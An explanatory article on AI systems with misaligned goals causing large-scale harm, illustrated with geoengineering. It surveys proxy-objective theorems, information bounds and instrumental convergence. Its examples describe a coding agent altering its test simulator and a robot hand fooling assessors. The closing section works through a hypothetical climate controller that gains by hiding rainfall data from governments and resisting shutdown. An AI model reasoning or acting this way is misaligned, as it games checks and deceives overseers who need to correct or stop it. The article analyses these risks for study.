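# Large-scale harm from AI systems pursuing misaligned goals, including through geoengineering

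## The concern in outline: harm as a by-product of a goal

An artificial intelligence (AI) system could do widespread damage without any hostile aim. If its goal leaves out something that people need, and it has the means to change the physical world, it may use up or destroy that thing while pursuing the goal. AI safety researchers call the goal a system actually pursues *misaligned* if it differs from what the people affected want. Geoengineering, which has become a standard example, is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, either by reflecting sunlight away from the Earth or by removing carbon dioxide from the air. One such decision can affect every country, and some of its effects are hard to undo.

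The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on risks from powerful technologies, briefly stated the concern in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for general readers that it put online in 2015. The institute imagined a *superintelligent* system, meaning one better than people at all cognitive tasks, in charge of an ambitious geoengineering project. It wrote that the system "might wreak havoc with our ecosystem as a side effect" and might treat human attempts to stop it as a threat.

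That sentence joins two claims which need separate arguments. The claim about the ecosystem concerns damage from the task itself, and it requires only that the objective leave something out and that the system be good at its job. The claim about resistance requires more. The system's model of the world must include the possibility that people will interrupt it, interruption must lower its chances of success, and it must have some way of preventing the interruption. Either claim could be true without the other. A system might ruin a fishery and then stop the moment someone told it to, so the damage would depend on how quickly people noticed. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that staying in operation can be useful for reaching a goal, but add that such an incentive in an idealised model does not show that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed.

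The institute illustrated the claim about damage with two comparisons. In the first, a passenger tells an obedient self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arrives covered in vomit and chased by helicopters because the car did literally what the passenger asked. In the second, engineers are about to flood a valley with an anthill in it for a hydroelectric project. They have nothing against ants, but their plans don't take ants into account.

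Dario Amodei and colleagues later gave a household example of the same mechanism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which a robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. In a large and varied environment, an objective about one aspect of the world may amount to indifference about all the others, and a system that optimises it might cause major disruption to do the task slightly better.

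### Russell's two climate examples

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given the argument its two best-known climate versions. Wells, in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?*, reported a BBC radio interview in which Russell described the first. People ask a very intelligent climate control system to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial concentration, and the system finds that the easiest way is to get rid of all human beings. Russell then supposed that the designers had ruled out any solution that kills people. The system might instead persuade people to have fewer children, which would eventually bring the population to zero.

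The amended version is more instructive because the ban ruled out one method but left the objective unchanged, so the next-easiest method produced the same result.

In his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures, Russell described more cautious designers. They ask for a remedy for ocean acidification, the change in seawater chemistry caused by absorbed carbon dioxide, and require that it leave no toxic by-products and harm no fish. The system devises a catalyst that restores the oceans through a very fast chemical reaction. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which the designers had not thought to protect, and people suffocate.

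Neither story is good physical science. If everyone vanished tomorrow, a substantial part of the carbon dioxide people have emitted would stay in the air for more than a thousand years, so a system with Russell's target would still have to find a way to remove it. With a quarter of the oxygen gone, breathing at sea level would be roughly like breathing at 2,400 metres today, which is lower than Bogotá. Such a loss would be terrible for highland populations, for people with weak hearts or lungs and probably for many other species, but it would not by itself suffocate everyone. These errors don't affect Russell's argument that an instruction in the form of a list of prohibitions protects only what its writers thought of.

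The roboticist Rodney Brooks raises a more serious objection. He holds that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set it would understand the problems it was causing them. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, grants that the system may understand perfectly well. But if its best plan causes problems for people, those problems must involve things that people value and left out of the goal. Knowing about the problems may help the system predict what people will do, but it gives the system no reason to prefer a different plan.

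The reply works for a machine that optimises a fixed objective, the design Russell calls the standard model of AI. It is less decisive for systems that learn their behaviour from examples and rewards. Sienicki and Sienicki note that training a system with rewards does not establish that it will aim to maximise them once in use. The system might have learned some of the concern for people that its written objective lacked, or it might have learned a goal that nobody wrote down. Researchers would need experiments to find out which happens, because the answer does not follow from Russell's logic.

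### Terms, with one running example

Suppose a group of governments puts an AI system in charge of cooling the planet. The system decides when and where aircraft release reflective particles high in the atmosphere, and its instructions are to keep the world's average temperature below a certain limit.

The system's *goal* is the outcome it actually pursues, here an average temperature below the limit. Having a goal in this sense does not require feelings or consciousness. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose flight is easiest to explain by saying that it has the goal of hitting its target, whether or not it experiences anything.

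The governments want a climate in which people, crops and wildlife do well. They cannot measure that directly, so they choose a number that usually goes with it, the average temperature. This is their *proxy objective*, a measurable target that stands in for what the designers want. A proxy can track the real aim closely for decades and still be a poor target to optimise, because a system may find ways to change the number that do not help the aim, or that damage it.

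A *side effect* is a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. If the particles reduced rainfall over a farming region while the average temperature stayed on target, the lost rain would be a side effect. A side effect can be far larger than the intended effect, and it can be welcome.

The system may also pursue *instrumental goals*, which are goals it has because they help it reach another goal. More aircraft and a secure electricity supply would help to keep the temperature down, and on some assumptions so would making sure that no one cancels the programme.

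*Instrumental harm* is harm done as a means to a goal or as a by-product of pursuing it, and not for its own sake. Russell's examples include both kinds. In the carbon dioxide story, the system gets rid of people as its way of reaching the target. In the ocean story, the loss of oxygen is a by-product, since the system would have reached its target just as well if the reaction had used up something harmless. A slightly different plan may prevent a harmful by-product while serving the goal almost as well, but preventing harm that is the means requires the system to give up the plan that its objective ranks highest.

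*Physical leverage* is how much a system's decisions can change the physical world. An AI system that answers students' questions about the atmosphere has very little. The same software would have a great deal if it commanded the aircraft, even though it would be no more intelligent. A system can also have leverage without directly controlling machines. The Future of Life Institute argues that a superintelligent system would need only an internet connection, because it could pay or manipulate people to do its bidding. Sienicki and Sienicki make the more modest point that a system that can only produce text has indirect influence whenever people act on its recommendations.

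### Misuse, malfunction and electricity bills

AI could also damage the climate or the wider environment in other ways, which call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, distinguishes four kinds of risk. In *misuse*, a user deliberately instructs a system to cause harm. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. *Structural risks* arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems, and changing only one of them would not have prevented the harm.

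Misuse is the easiest to tell apart from misalignment, because somebody intends the harm. If a government ordered an AI system to ruin a rival's harvests by altering the weather, that would be misuse, and the system would be doing what its user asked. Making systems more faithful to their users does not prevent misuse and may make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some methods could in principle avoid this trade-off. Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, imagines a would-be world conqueror who deploys a badly designed system and destroys the world instead.

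Malfunction is harder to separate from this concern, because in ordinary speech any machine that does damage has gone wrong. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, lacks the information that a transmission line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout by overloading the line. A useful test is whether more information would have prevented the harm. The grid agent would have routed the power elsewhere if it had been told about the worn line. The system in the ocean story could have complete information about oxygen and human lungs and still go ahead. It has no defect in the usual sense. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a system can carry out its task effectively and still produce the consequences its designers were trying to avoid.

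The geoengineering project in the Future of Life Institute's example could count as either misalignment or a mistake, depending on whether the system foresaw the damage to the ecosystem. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other standard engineering practices work well when there is no adversary. This is less reassuring for the climate than for a power grid, because engineers can test a grid controller on one district but have no separate atmosphere for testing a climate intervention, and some of its effects would appear only at full scale. Two of the precautions Shah and colleagues recommend against mistakes are therefore directly relevant to geoengineering: staged deployment and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

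Data centres' use of electricity and water already harms the environment, but people choose to build and run the centres, as they do with other industrial plants, and the harm would be the same whatever goals the software pursued. It would be instrumental harm if an AI system itself sought more energy because energy helped it to reach its goal.

### Four conditions

In *If We Succeed*, Russell names only two ingredients for catastrophe: a highly competent machine, and people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly. The argument is easier to examine with two further conditions written out. For the harm to happen, all four must hold together:

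1. The goal omits something vital, as the designers in the ocean story omitted oxygen.
2. The system is competent enough to find and carry out a plan that works. A climate controller that could not shift the temperature would be a waste of money and not much else.
3. The system has physical leverage, through equipment it controls or through people who carry out its decisions.
4. Nobody corrects it in time, whether because nobody notices, because nobody has the authority to step in, or because the system prevents it.

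Whether harm is noticed in time depends on the process causing it as much as on the people watching. A bad instruction to a power station may do its damage in minutes, while a shift in rainfall might take years to stand out from natural variation.

Much of the disagreement about how worried to be is about whether competence is enough to bring about the last two conditions, access to the world and weak safeguards. Russell thinks that a sufficiently capable machine would act in advance to stop people from interfering with its objective, and the Future of Life Institute's writers think that it could get all the leverage it needed over the internet. If they are right, only Russell's two conditions are needed, and safety depends on getting the goal right. Sienicki and Sienicki treat access and weak safeguards as separate conditions, and they insist that evidence for one step in a chain of events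 is not evidence for the next. On their view, people who failed to write a complete goal could still prevent harm by withholding control of the equipment or requiring a human signature before each large release of particles. This view looks right for systems of limited ability, whose access depends on what their operators grant them, but it is much less clear how far it holds as ability grows.

The geoengineering project, the depopulated planet and the missing oxygen are all thought experiments. No AI system controls a climate intervention today, so the third condition does not yet hold for the climate.

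## Why a goal that leaves something out can destroy it

People leave most of what they care about out of their instructions, and usually nothing bad happens. A plumber fixing a tap does not flood the kitchen to save time, even if nobody mentioned the kitchen. In Russell's story, the designers forgot to mention oxygen and people suffocated, but we cannot tell from a story which omissions are harmless and which are fatal. Researchers have used mathematics to try to work out what must be true of a goal, a system and a world for an omission to end in loss.

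### Three things that share a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about, where higher is better. True value, U, increases whenever any attribute increases. The world cannot supply unlimited amounts of everything, so a constraint function, C, determines which states are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so once the world reaches the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

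The person cannot change the world directly and relies on a robot. Nobody can list everything that matters, so the person gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world in small steps, by any route, until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

Suppose the robot is the climate controller from the running example. With invented numbers, cooling, rainfall and ozone share a budget of 30 units, and true value is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit of something adds less value than the one before. The world starts with 4 units of cooling and 13 each of rainfall and ozone. Governments tell the system to maximise cooling, and it takes the units it needs equally from rainfall and ozone.

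| Cooling (the proxy) | Rainfall | Ozone | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 13 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 17 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 8.9 |
| 29 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

The proxy improves in every row. True value also improves at first, because cooling starts out scarce and a unit of it is worth more than the rainfall and ozone it replaces. True value peaks at 10 units each of cooling, rainfall and ozone. Beyond about 17 units of cooling, people are worse off than they were at the start. The last unit of cooling lowers true value by 1.3, nearly five times the total gain from raising cooling from 4 to 10.

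The system continues past 10 because its objective does not change there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Suppose rainfall were still above its minimum. The system could give up a little rainfall, use the freed budget for a little more cooling and score higher, so the state would not be final. The result holds for any optimisation method that brings the proxy to its maximum.

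Adding outcomes to the list helps, but not always enough. If the governments reward cooling and rainfall and forget only ozone, the system ends at (15, 15, 0), which is worth 7.7 and is still worse than the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. If something outside the system's control kept rainfall and ozone at 8 units or more, the same controller with the same defective goal would finish at (14, 8, 8). That outcome is worth 9.4, so the governments would be better off than if they had never switched the controller on.

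### When the loss has no limit

In the table the damage stops at 5.5, because rainfall and ozone cannot go below zero and zero is not infinitely bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the damage has no such limit exactly when, for every level of true value u, the set of possible states worth at least u is bounded. This means that going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

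If the condition holds, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually lowers true value to u or below, however low u is, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, a robot could optimise at least one incomplete proxy forever while true value kept returning to a fixed level.

Small changes to the invented example show both cases. If people value each attribute by its logarithm, which suits things nobody can live without, true value starts at 6.5 and peaks at 6.9. It falls to −10.4 when only a thousandth of a unit each of rainfall and ozone remains, and keeps falling without limit as they approach zero. If people instead value every unit of everything equally, however much they already have, the system can move the whole budget into cooling and true value stays at 30.

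The difference lies in what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the amount of true value that a unit of the budget adds when used on a given attribute. If sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, then shifting more of the budget to the attributes in the proxy adds less and less value, while each cut to the omitted attributes does at least as much harm as the one before. They prove that this is enough to cause unlimited loss, given a low enough floor and two technical conditions: value and cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the cost of increasing an attribute must not approach zero. Most things people need seem to work like this, as when a second litre of water a day matters less than the first.

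The most questionable assumption is the shared budget, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built into their model rather than observed in the world. Some things that people value rise together. For example, cooling that slowed the melting of ice sheets would protect coasts even if the goal didn't mention them, and a system would have no reason to harm them until it had used up every way of cooling that left them alone. The theorem therefore applies to extreme optimisation, when the easy gains are gone and everything competes with everything else, and a weak system may never reach that point.

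Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they reward the system only for those two. In the simulation, overall value rises, levels off and then drops below where it began. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes they reward. The simulation uses made-up functions to illustrate the theorem, so it is not evidence about any actual platform.

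### Repairs to the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell go on to change the set-up in several ways, and some of the changes rescue the person.

The simplest fix is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. If nothing outside the proxy changes, and the proxy scores the attributes it includes as people would, then any gain on the proxy is a gain in true value. In the climate example, a controller that may change only cooling can do nothing, because the whole budget is already in use. If its goal includes cooling and rainfall, and ozone stays at 13, it will divide the other 17 units equally and reach (8.5, 8.5, 13), worth 9.44. The fix is hard to engineer because the robot has to leave unchanged a large number of things that, by assumption, nobody was able to list.

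People could instead check on the robot at regular intervals, and change its proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because before the first check the robot might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a minute gain on the proxy. The only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately, which achieves nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never reduces an omitted attribute unless doing so raises the proxy. People can then reward whichever attributes currently have the highest sensitivity, and true value is certain to rise as long as the world stays close to the state they last inspected.

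In the climate example, they would reward cooling while it was scarce and stop when it reached 10. But improvement may stop being guaranteed before then. If the controller happened to make all its reductions in rainfall and none in ozone, cooling and rainfall would tie at 8.5, and further improvement would no longer be guaranteed with a proxy that can include only one attribute.

Under this remedy, the robot must not change the world faster than people can notice and respond. A recommendation system may need a check every week. A climate controller would have to act very slowly, because changes in rainfall take so long to detect. The robot must also leave people able to change its goal, a requirement that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note but do not derive.

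Combining the two ideas gives the best result. At each step, people name only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the robot trades one against the other while holding everything else constant. In the climate example, true value rises from 9.21 to 9.44, 9.47 and then 9.48, close to the best possible 9.49. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure always converges to an optimum, but the robot must be able to hold unlisted attributes constant and wait for correction.

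### How much a safe goal would have to contain

Developers are more likely to train a modern AI system on many thousands of human judgements than to give it a list of attributes. Those judgements may cover rainfall and ozone even if nobody planned it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) therefore do not assume such a list. They ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable system can optimise it safely.

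Their results concern what they call *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on outcomes. Developers want to use such objectives because they can reward a system for doing something nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. The alternative is to judge the system's actions themselves, for instance by training it to imitate people.

In this set-up, a designer has true preferences, under which each outcome has a value between −1 and 1. The designer writes or trains a proxy for them before anyone knows exactly what the system's environment will make possible. The system then learns the environment thoroughly and picks the policy with the highest expected score on the proxy.

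Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best that a policy can do on average if it contains no information about either the environment or people's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, doing no great harm, and life goes on as before. The *primordial value* is the best that people can get when a system optimises with full competence for an objective that contains no information about what they want. A superintelligent robot with a random objective would rearrange the world into something that happened to score well, and people would probably not survive in it. A performance is catastrophic if its true value falls below a chosen threshold between these two levels. Depending on the threshold, a catastrophe can be anything from an outcome rather worse than having no AI to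 ruin.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, and outages fall. The code would now fail the simulator tests, so the agent modifies the simulator too. The grid now has few outages and its code passes the tests, but it is heading for a huge blackout. An agent that acted at random could hardly have done this, since it would struggle to get a single change accepted.

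Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can rule out any failure once they have identified it. In this story, for example, they could forbid changes to the simulator. But the researchers argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance, and they try to quantify that claim.

The number comes from a lower bound, their Theorem 1. If the system's performance is to reach the safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about people's true preferences:

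minimum bits = D ÷ a

D = t × log₂(t ÷ b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) ÷ (1 − b))

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is a baseline equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D measures how far the required performance is from what an uninformed objective would deliver. An outcome's *attainability* is the probability that a system with full knowledge of the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments the designer thought possible. The quantity a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

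Attainability matters because even a perfect description of one safe outcome doesn't make a system safe. If that outcome is impossible, the system will pursue whatever ranks next. The proxy therefore has to rank a long series of fallback outcomes correctly, roughly 1 ÷ a of them.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, D is about 4 bits. The table gives the minimum for this baseline and two others.

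| Attainability | Baseline 0.1 | Baseline 0.001 | Baseline 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.7 bits | 4 bits | 9 bits |
| One in a million | 740,000 bits | 4 million bits | 9 million bits |
| One in a trillion | 740 billion bits | 4 trillion bits | 9 trillion bits |

One common way to train a proxy is to show people two results and ask which they prefer. Each answer gives at most one bit of information. Collecting four million answers would be expensive but feasible for a large company, while collecting four trillion would require about 500 answers from every person alive.

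### What the bound rests on

Whether a safe objective is feasible thus depends mostly on attainability, which nobody has measured for any real system. Marklund and colleagues think it plausible that the coding agent's fallback list might contain "millions or billions" of outcomes, but they give no calculation to support this.

They also suggest that each entry might take terabytes to specify, which looks too pessimistic. D measures the information needed to pick out some acceptable future, which depends on how rare acceptable futures are, whereas describing one particular future in full might well take terabytes. For D to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline would have to be about one divided by two to the power of 16 trillion. Acceptable futures may be that rare among all conceivable streams of data, since nearly all such streams are noise. But a designer can exclude noise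 in very few words, which the theorem doesn't take into account.

Theorem 1 treats the values of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. But real preferences follow patterns. Anyone who knows that people must not suffocate also knows something about an enormous number of futures. The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable, although designers know that at least one tolerable world is attainable because they live in it.

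Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem with independence, and their Theorem 2 partly addresses it. They sort outcomes into groups, with all the outcomes in a group having the same value, and assume independence only between groups. The bound has the same form but uses the attainability of the most attainable group. They argue that this attainability may be no higher than that of a single outcome. Their argument assumes a world without chance, in which the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

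That assumption is hard to accept for the group of futures that matters most, those in which the coding agent changes nothing and engineers go on running the grid as they do now. These futures differ in weather, power demand and many other ways that nobody can predict, so any particular one is extremely unlikely. Yet the agent can bring about one or another of them almost every time by doing nothing. If designers can get the system to recognise those futures as a group, attainability is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to about 4 bits. Such an objective would be safe, but it wouldn't get the agent to do anything useful. These theorems leave open the question that matters in practice, which is how much more information it takes to get useful work as well.

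The bound is best read as a conditional claim. If a system cannot generalise from some outcomes to others, and its designers cannot name anything it can reliably achieve, then no realistic amount of data will make a fixed objective safe for it to pursue. How close real systems come to those conditions is an empirical question.

Marklund and colleagues present their result as a formal version of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen in more than one way. In the grid example, the agent corrupts the measure by altering the simulator. In the cooling example, the measure stays accurate, but the system pushes it past the range in which it tracked what people wanted. This second failure can be harder to catch, because anyone who tested the proxy between 4 and 10 units of cooling would have found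 that it agreed with true value at every point.

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3 is more encouraging. It considers a system that balances the proxy against a penalty for moving away from the harmless, uninformed policies, with an adjustable setting for how hard it optimises. They prove that however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and setting does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that some of the harmless policies might turn out better than others. They call the result *Goldilocks' law*. The cooling example is similar, since any controller that stopped before 17 units would have left people better off.

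The theorem establishes that a good setting exists, but it doesn't show how to find it or guarantee that the improvement will be large. The proof works by raising the setting very slightly from zero, and it assumes that the proxy's errors are random. A climate goal that leaves out rainfall has a systematic error, so the proof does not cover it.

All three theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective at the outset. Marklund and colleagues think that a system that kept learning people's preferences while it worked could do better. They add that developers often train a system with rewards, stop early and then freeze it, after which it is not explicitly optimising anything. They leave several questions for later work, including whether a frozen system might still behave as though it were optimising something.

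### Would a system that understands people take a goal literally?

Anyone who has used a chatbot will find the climate controller strangely stupid. If you ask a language model whether cooling the planet by stopping all rain is a good idea, it will explain in detail why it isn't.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid the problem of badly specified rewards because their goals are not mathematical functions. A *language agent* is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. They contrast it with an older system that was meant to stack a red toy brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A user can tell a language agent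 to "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model's common sense supplies what the instruction leaves out. The user can add "Do not harm humans" in the same way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also illustrate how their argument might change estimates of risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's figures imply about a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence, once it exists, leads to a catastrophe through misalignment. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's adjustments lower this to 0.05%, or to 1.9% in a milder version. They chose the size of the adjustments for illustration, so the results are no more reliable than the argument behind them.

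Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, repeats the objection and adds a small test. Russell had imagined a system that gives every living person tumours so that it can run medical trials and cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, on the ground that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives.

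This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction as people would, but weak evidence about what an agent would do. Thorstad's second question described the harmful plan openly, and the model only had to comment on it. An agent carrying out a task has to notice for itself that a step is harmful, and then give up something that its goal or its training rewards.

Thorstad has a stronger point about degree. A system that valued people's green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. Thorstad argues that one has to show that systems will undervalue human interests so badly that they accept catastrophe. The climate example supports this. If the controller gives rainfall and ozone 80% of their proper weight relative to cooling, instead of none as before, it ends at about (13.2, 8.4, 8.4), with a true value of 9.4, which is better than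 the start. Any weight above roughly 61% leaves people better off, while at 10% true value falls to 6.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is about attributes that are given no weight, and it might not apply to a system that had learned even a rough version of human concerns.

The usual reply, which Russell gave to Brooks, is that understanding a value differs from acting on it. An essay on the blog of Oxford University Press (2015) connects this question to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who sharply distinguished beliefs from desires. On Hume's view, learning more about the world can show someone how to get what they want, but should not change what they want. Followers of Immanuel Kant dispute that distinction. *Orthogonality*, a dialogue on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the usual reply by saying that aliens could learn to calculate which jokes people find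 funny without finding anything funny themselves.

The reply proves that a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it, but not that this will happen. It was strongest when researchers expected programmers to write a goal into a simple program that would become intelligent later, because the program would have its goal before it could understand what the programmers meant. Language models learn in the opposite order. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a system can know what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean without being moved by them, but notes that models now acquire such concepts very early, from a vast amount of human writing. When developers later reward a model for being helpful, the training can build on a concept the model already has. That makes it easier to end up with a system that cares about roughly the right thing, but does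 not guarantee it.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) found many runs in which a model under pressure to meet a target broke ethical, legal or safety rules and later judged its own conduct unethical. One of the 12 models they tested committed no violations, which suggests that such behavior is not inevitable.

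A further difficulty with the claim that language agents bypass the problem is that even if the goal is stated clearly, the model that interprets it was itself trained using a proxy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a simulated robot hand that was rewarded when human assessors thought it had grasped a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. They also mention language models that learned from human approval to tell users what they wanted to hear. Writing the goal in English removes one source of error, but people may still have made mistakes in training the model that interprets it.

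People who build a climate controller may not be able to rely on instructions in English anyway. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may do badly at tasks that require know-how or experiment, which would give developers a reason to return to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Deciding how many tonnes of particles to release, at what latitude and in which month, is such a task, and nobody has written down the answer for a language model to learn from. The designers would probably let a system practise on a simulated climate and score its attempts, so they would have to choose a numerical measure of success.

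## Why an AI with almost any goal might resist being stopped

Most ways of repairing a faulty goal depend on people noticing the damage and then changing the goal or switching the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that their robot would let this happen. A capable system might not, because it will usually achieve less of its goal, whatever that is, once it is off.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this argument with a chess-playing robot, a machine that hardly anyone would find threatening, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk. A robot that is turned off can't play chess. That is a very bad outcome by the robot's own measure, so it will try to prevent being turned off, even though it has no fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic, although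 very smart adults kept arguing against it.

### Two lists of useful goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain *drives*, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. One is self-protection. Another is self-improvement, since a better algorithm helps a system in every later task. A system also has reason to keep its goal from changing. If somebody gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, it would spend its future working against everything it values now. Finally, a system has reason to gather space, time, matter and energy, because almost any project benefits from having more of them.

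Omohundro doubted that simple prohibitions would help. If designers forbade a system from altering its own code, it might build a separate program to do the forbidden work.

The argument assumes that advanced systems will act as though they were maximising a single measure of value, which economists call *utility*. In the talk, Omohundro defended this assumption with the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy without being better off by its own standards. A self-improving system would have reason to remove such flaws.

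In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized Omohundro's drives into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Under this thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of *final goals* (goals an agent pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations. Bostrom listed five instrumental goals and noted exceptions to each.

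| Instrumental goal | Why it serves many final goals | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | An agent that still exists can act to bring its goal about | A copy would do the work equally well |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with another goal would not work for this one | Changing the goal would win other agents' trust |
| Thinking better and knowing more | Better decisions make success more likely | Reliable expert advice is available |
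| Better technology | The same inputs produce more of what the agent wants | Development costs more than the results are worth |
| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to get |

The sea squirt is one exception. When young, it swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there for life. It then has little use for part of its brain, and digests it.

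An AI with a modest goal may still seek more resources. Bostrom imagined an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use extra resources to keep recounting them, since each count would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It would stop only if checking had a downside for it or if it valued something else more. A climate controller that had already met its temperature limit could likewise keep adding sensors and spare aircraft, doing some harm to the environment.

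Bostrom pointed out that software can move between computers or make exact copies of itself, so a system may have more reason to protect its goal than the machine it runs on. Omohundro added in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that a system could spread its copies out, which would make the loss of any one less serious.

In the invented cooling example, a controller whose only goal is cooling ends with 30 units of cooling, while one whose goal also includes rainfall ends with 15. Moving the first controller to a new computer would not reduce the cooling, but changing its goal to protect rainfall too would halve it. People would see that change as a correction, but the controller would have a reason to prevent it, because the change leads to a worse result by its original goal.

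Philosophers dispute this part of the thesis. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### What resistance is worth

Suppose that finishing its task is worth V to a system and that being off is worth nothing. People will shut it down with probability p, and it can prevent this at a cost of c. If it leaves matters alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it resists, it gets V − c. The gain from resisting is the difference:

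gain = pV − c

If an AI values finishing its task at 100 and has a 10% chance of being shut down first, not resisting has an expected value of 90. If resisting prevents the shutdown but reduces that value by 2, resisting is worth 98. The AI therefore gains 8 by resisting, unless it values accepting a human decision at 8 or more.

The formula assumes that resistance always works. If resistance only halved the chance of shutdown, the gain would fall to 3, and a serious risk of discovery could make it negative.

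Suppose a climate programme has 50 years left to run, and its controller values each year below the temperature limit at 2, or 100 in all. Rain has begun to fail over a farming region, and the governments in charge will soon vote on whether to stop the programme. The controller estimates a 10% chance that they will, an expected loss of 10. It could avoid that loss by withholding its rainfall measurements until after the vote. Doing so would reduce the value by 2, for a net gain of 8. With ten years left the net gain would be zero, and with fewer it would be negative, so limiting how long the controller runs is a real safeguard.

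Suppose instead that the controller publishes the measurements and the governments vote to stop. Shutdown is now almost certain unless the controller prevents it, so p is close to 1 and, with the same downside as before, the gain from resisting is about 98. A respect for human decisions worth 10 would have been enough to make the controller report honestly before the vote, but not to make it obey the order to stop. That respect reliably prevents resistance only if it outweighs everything the system could still gain by continuing.

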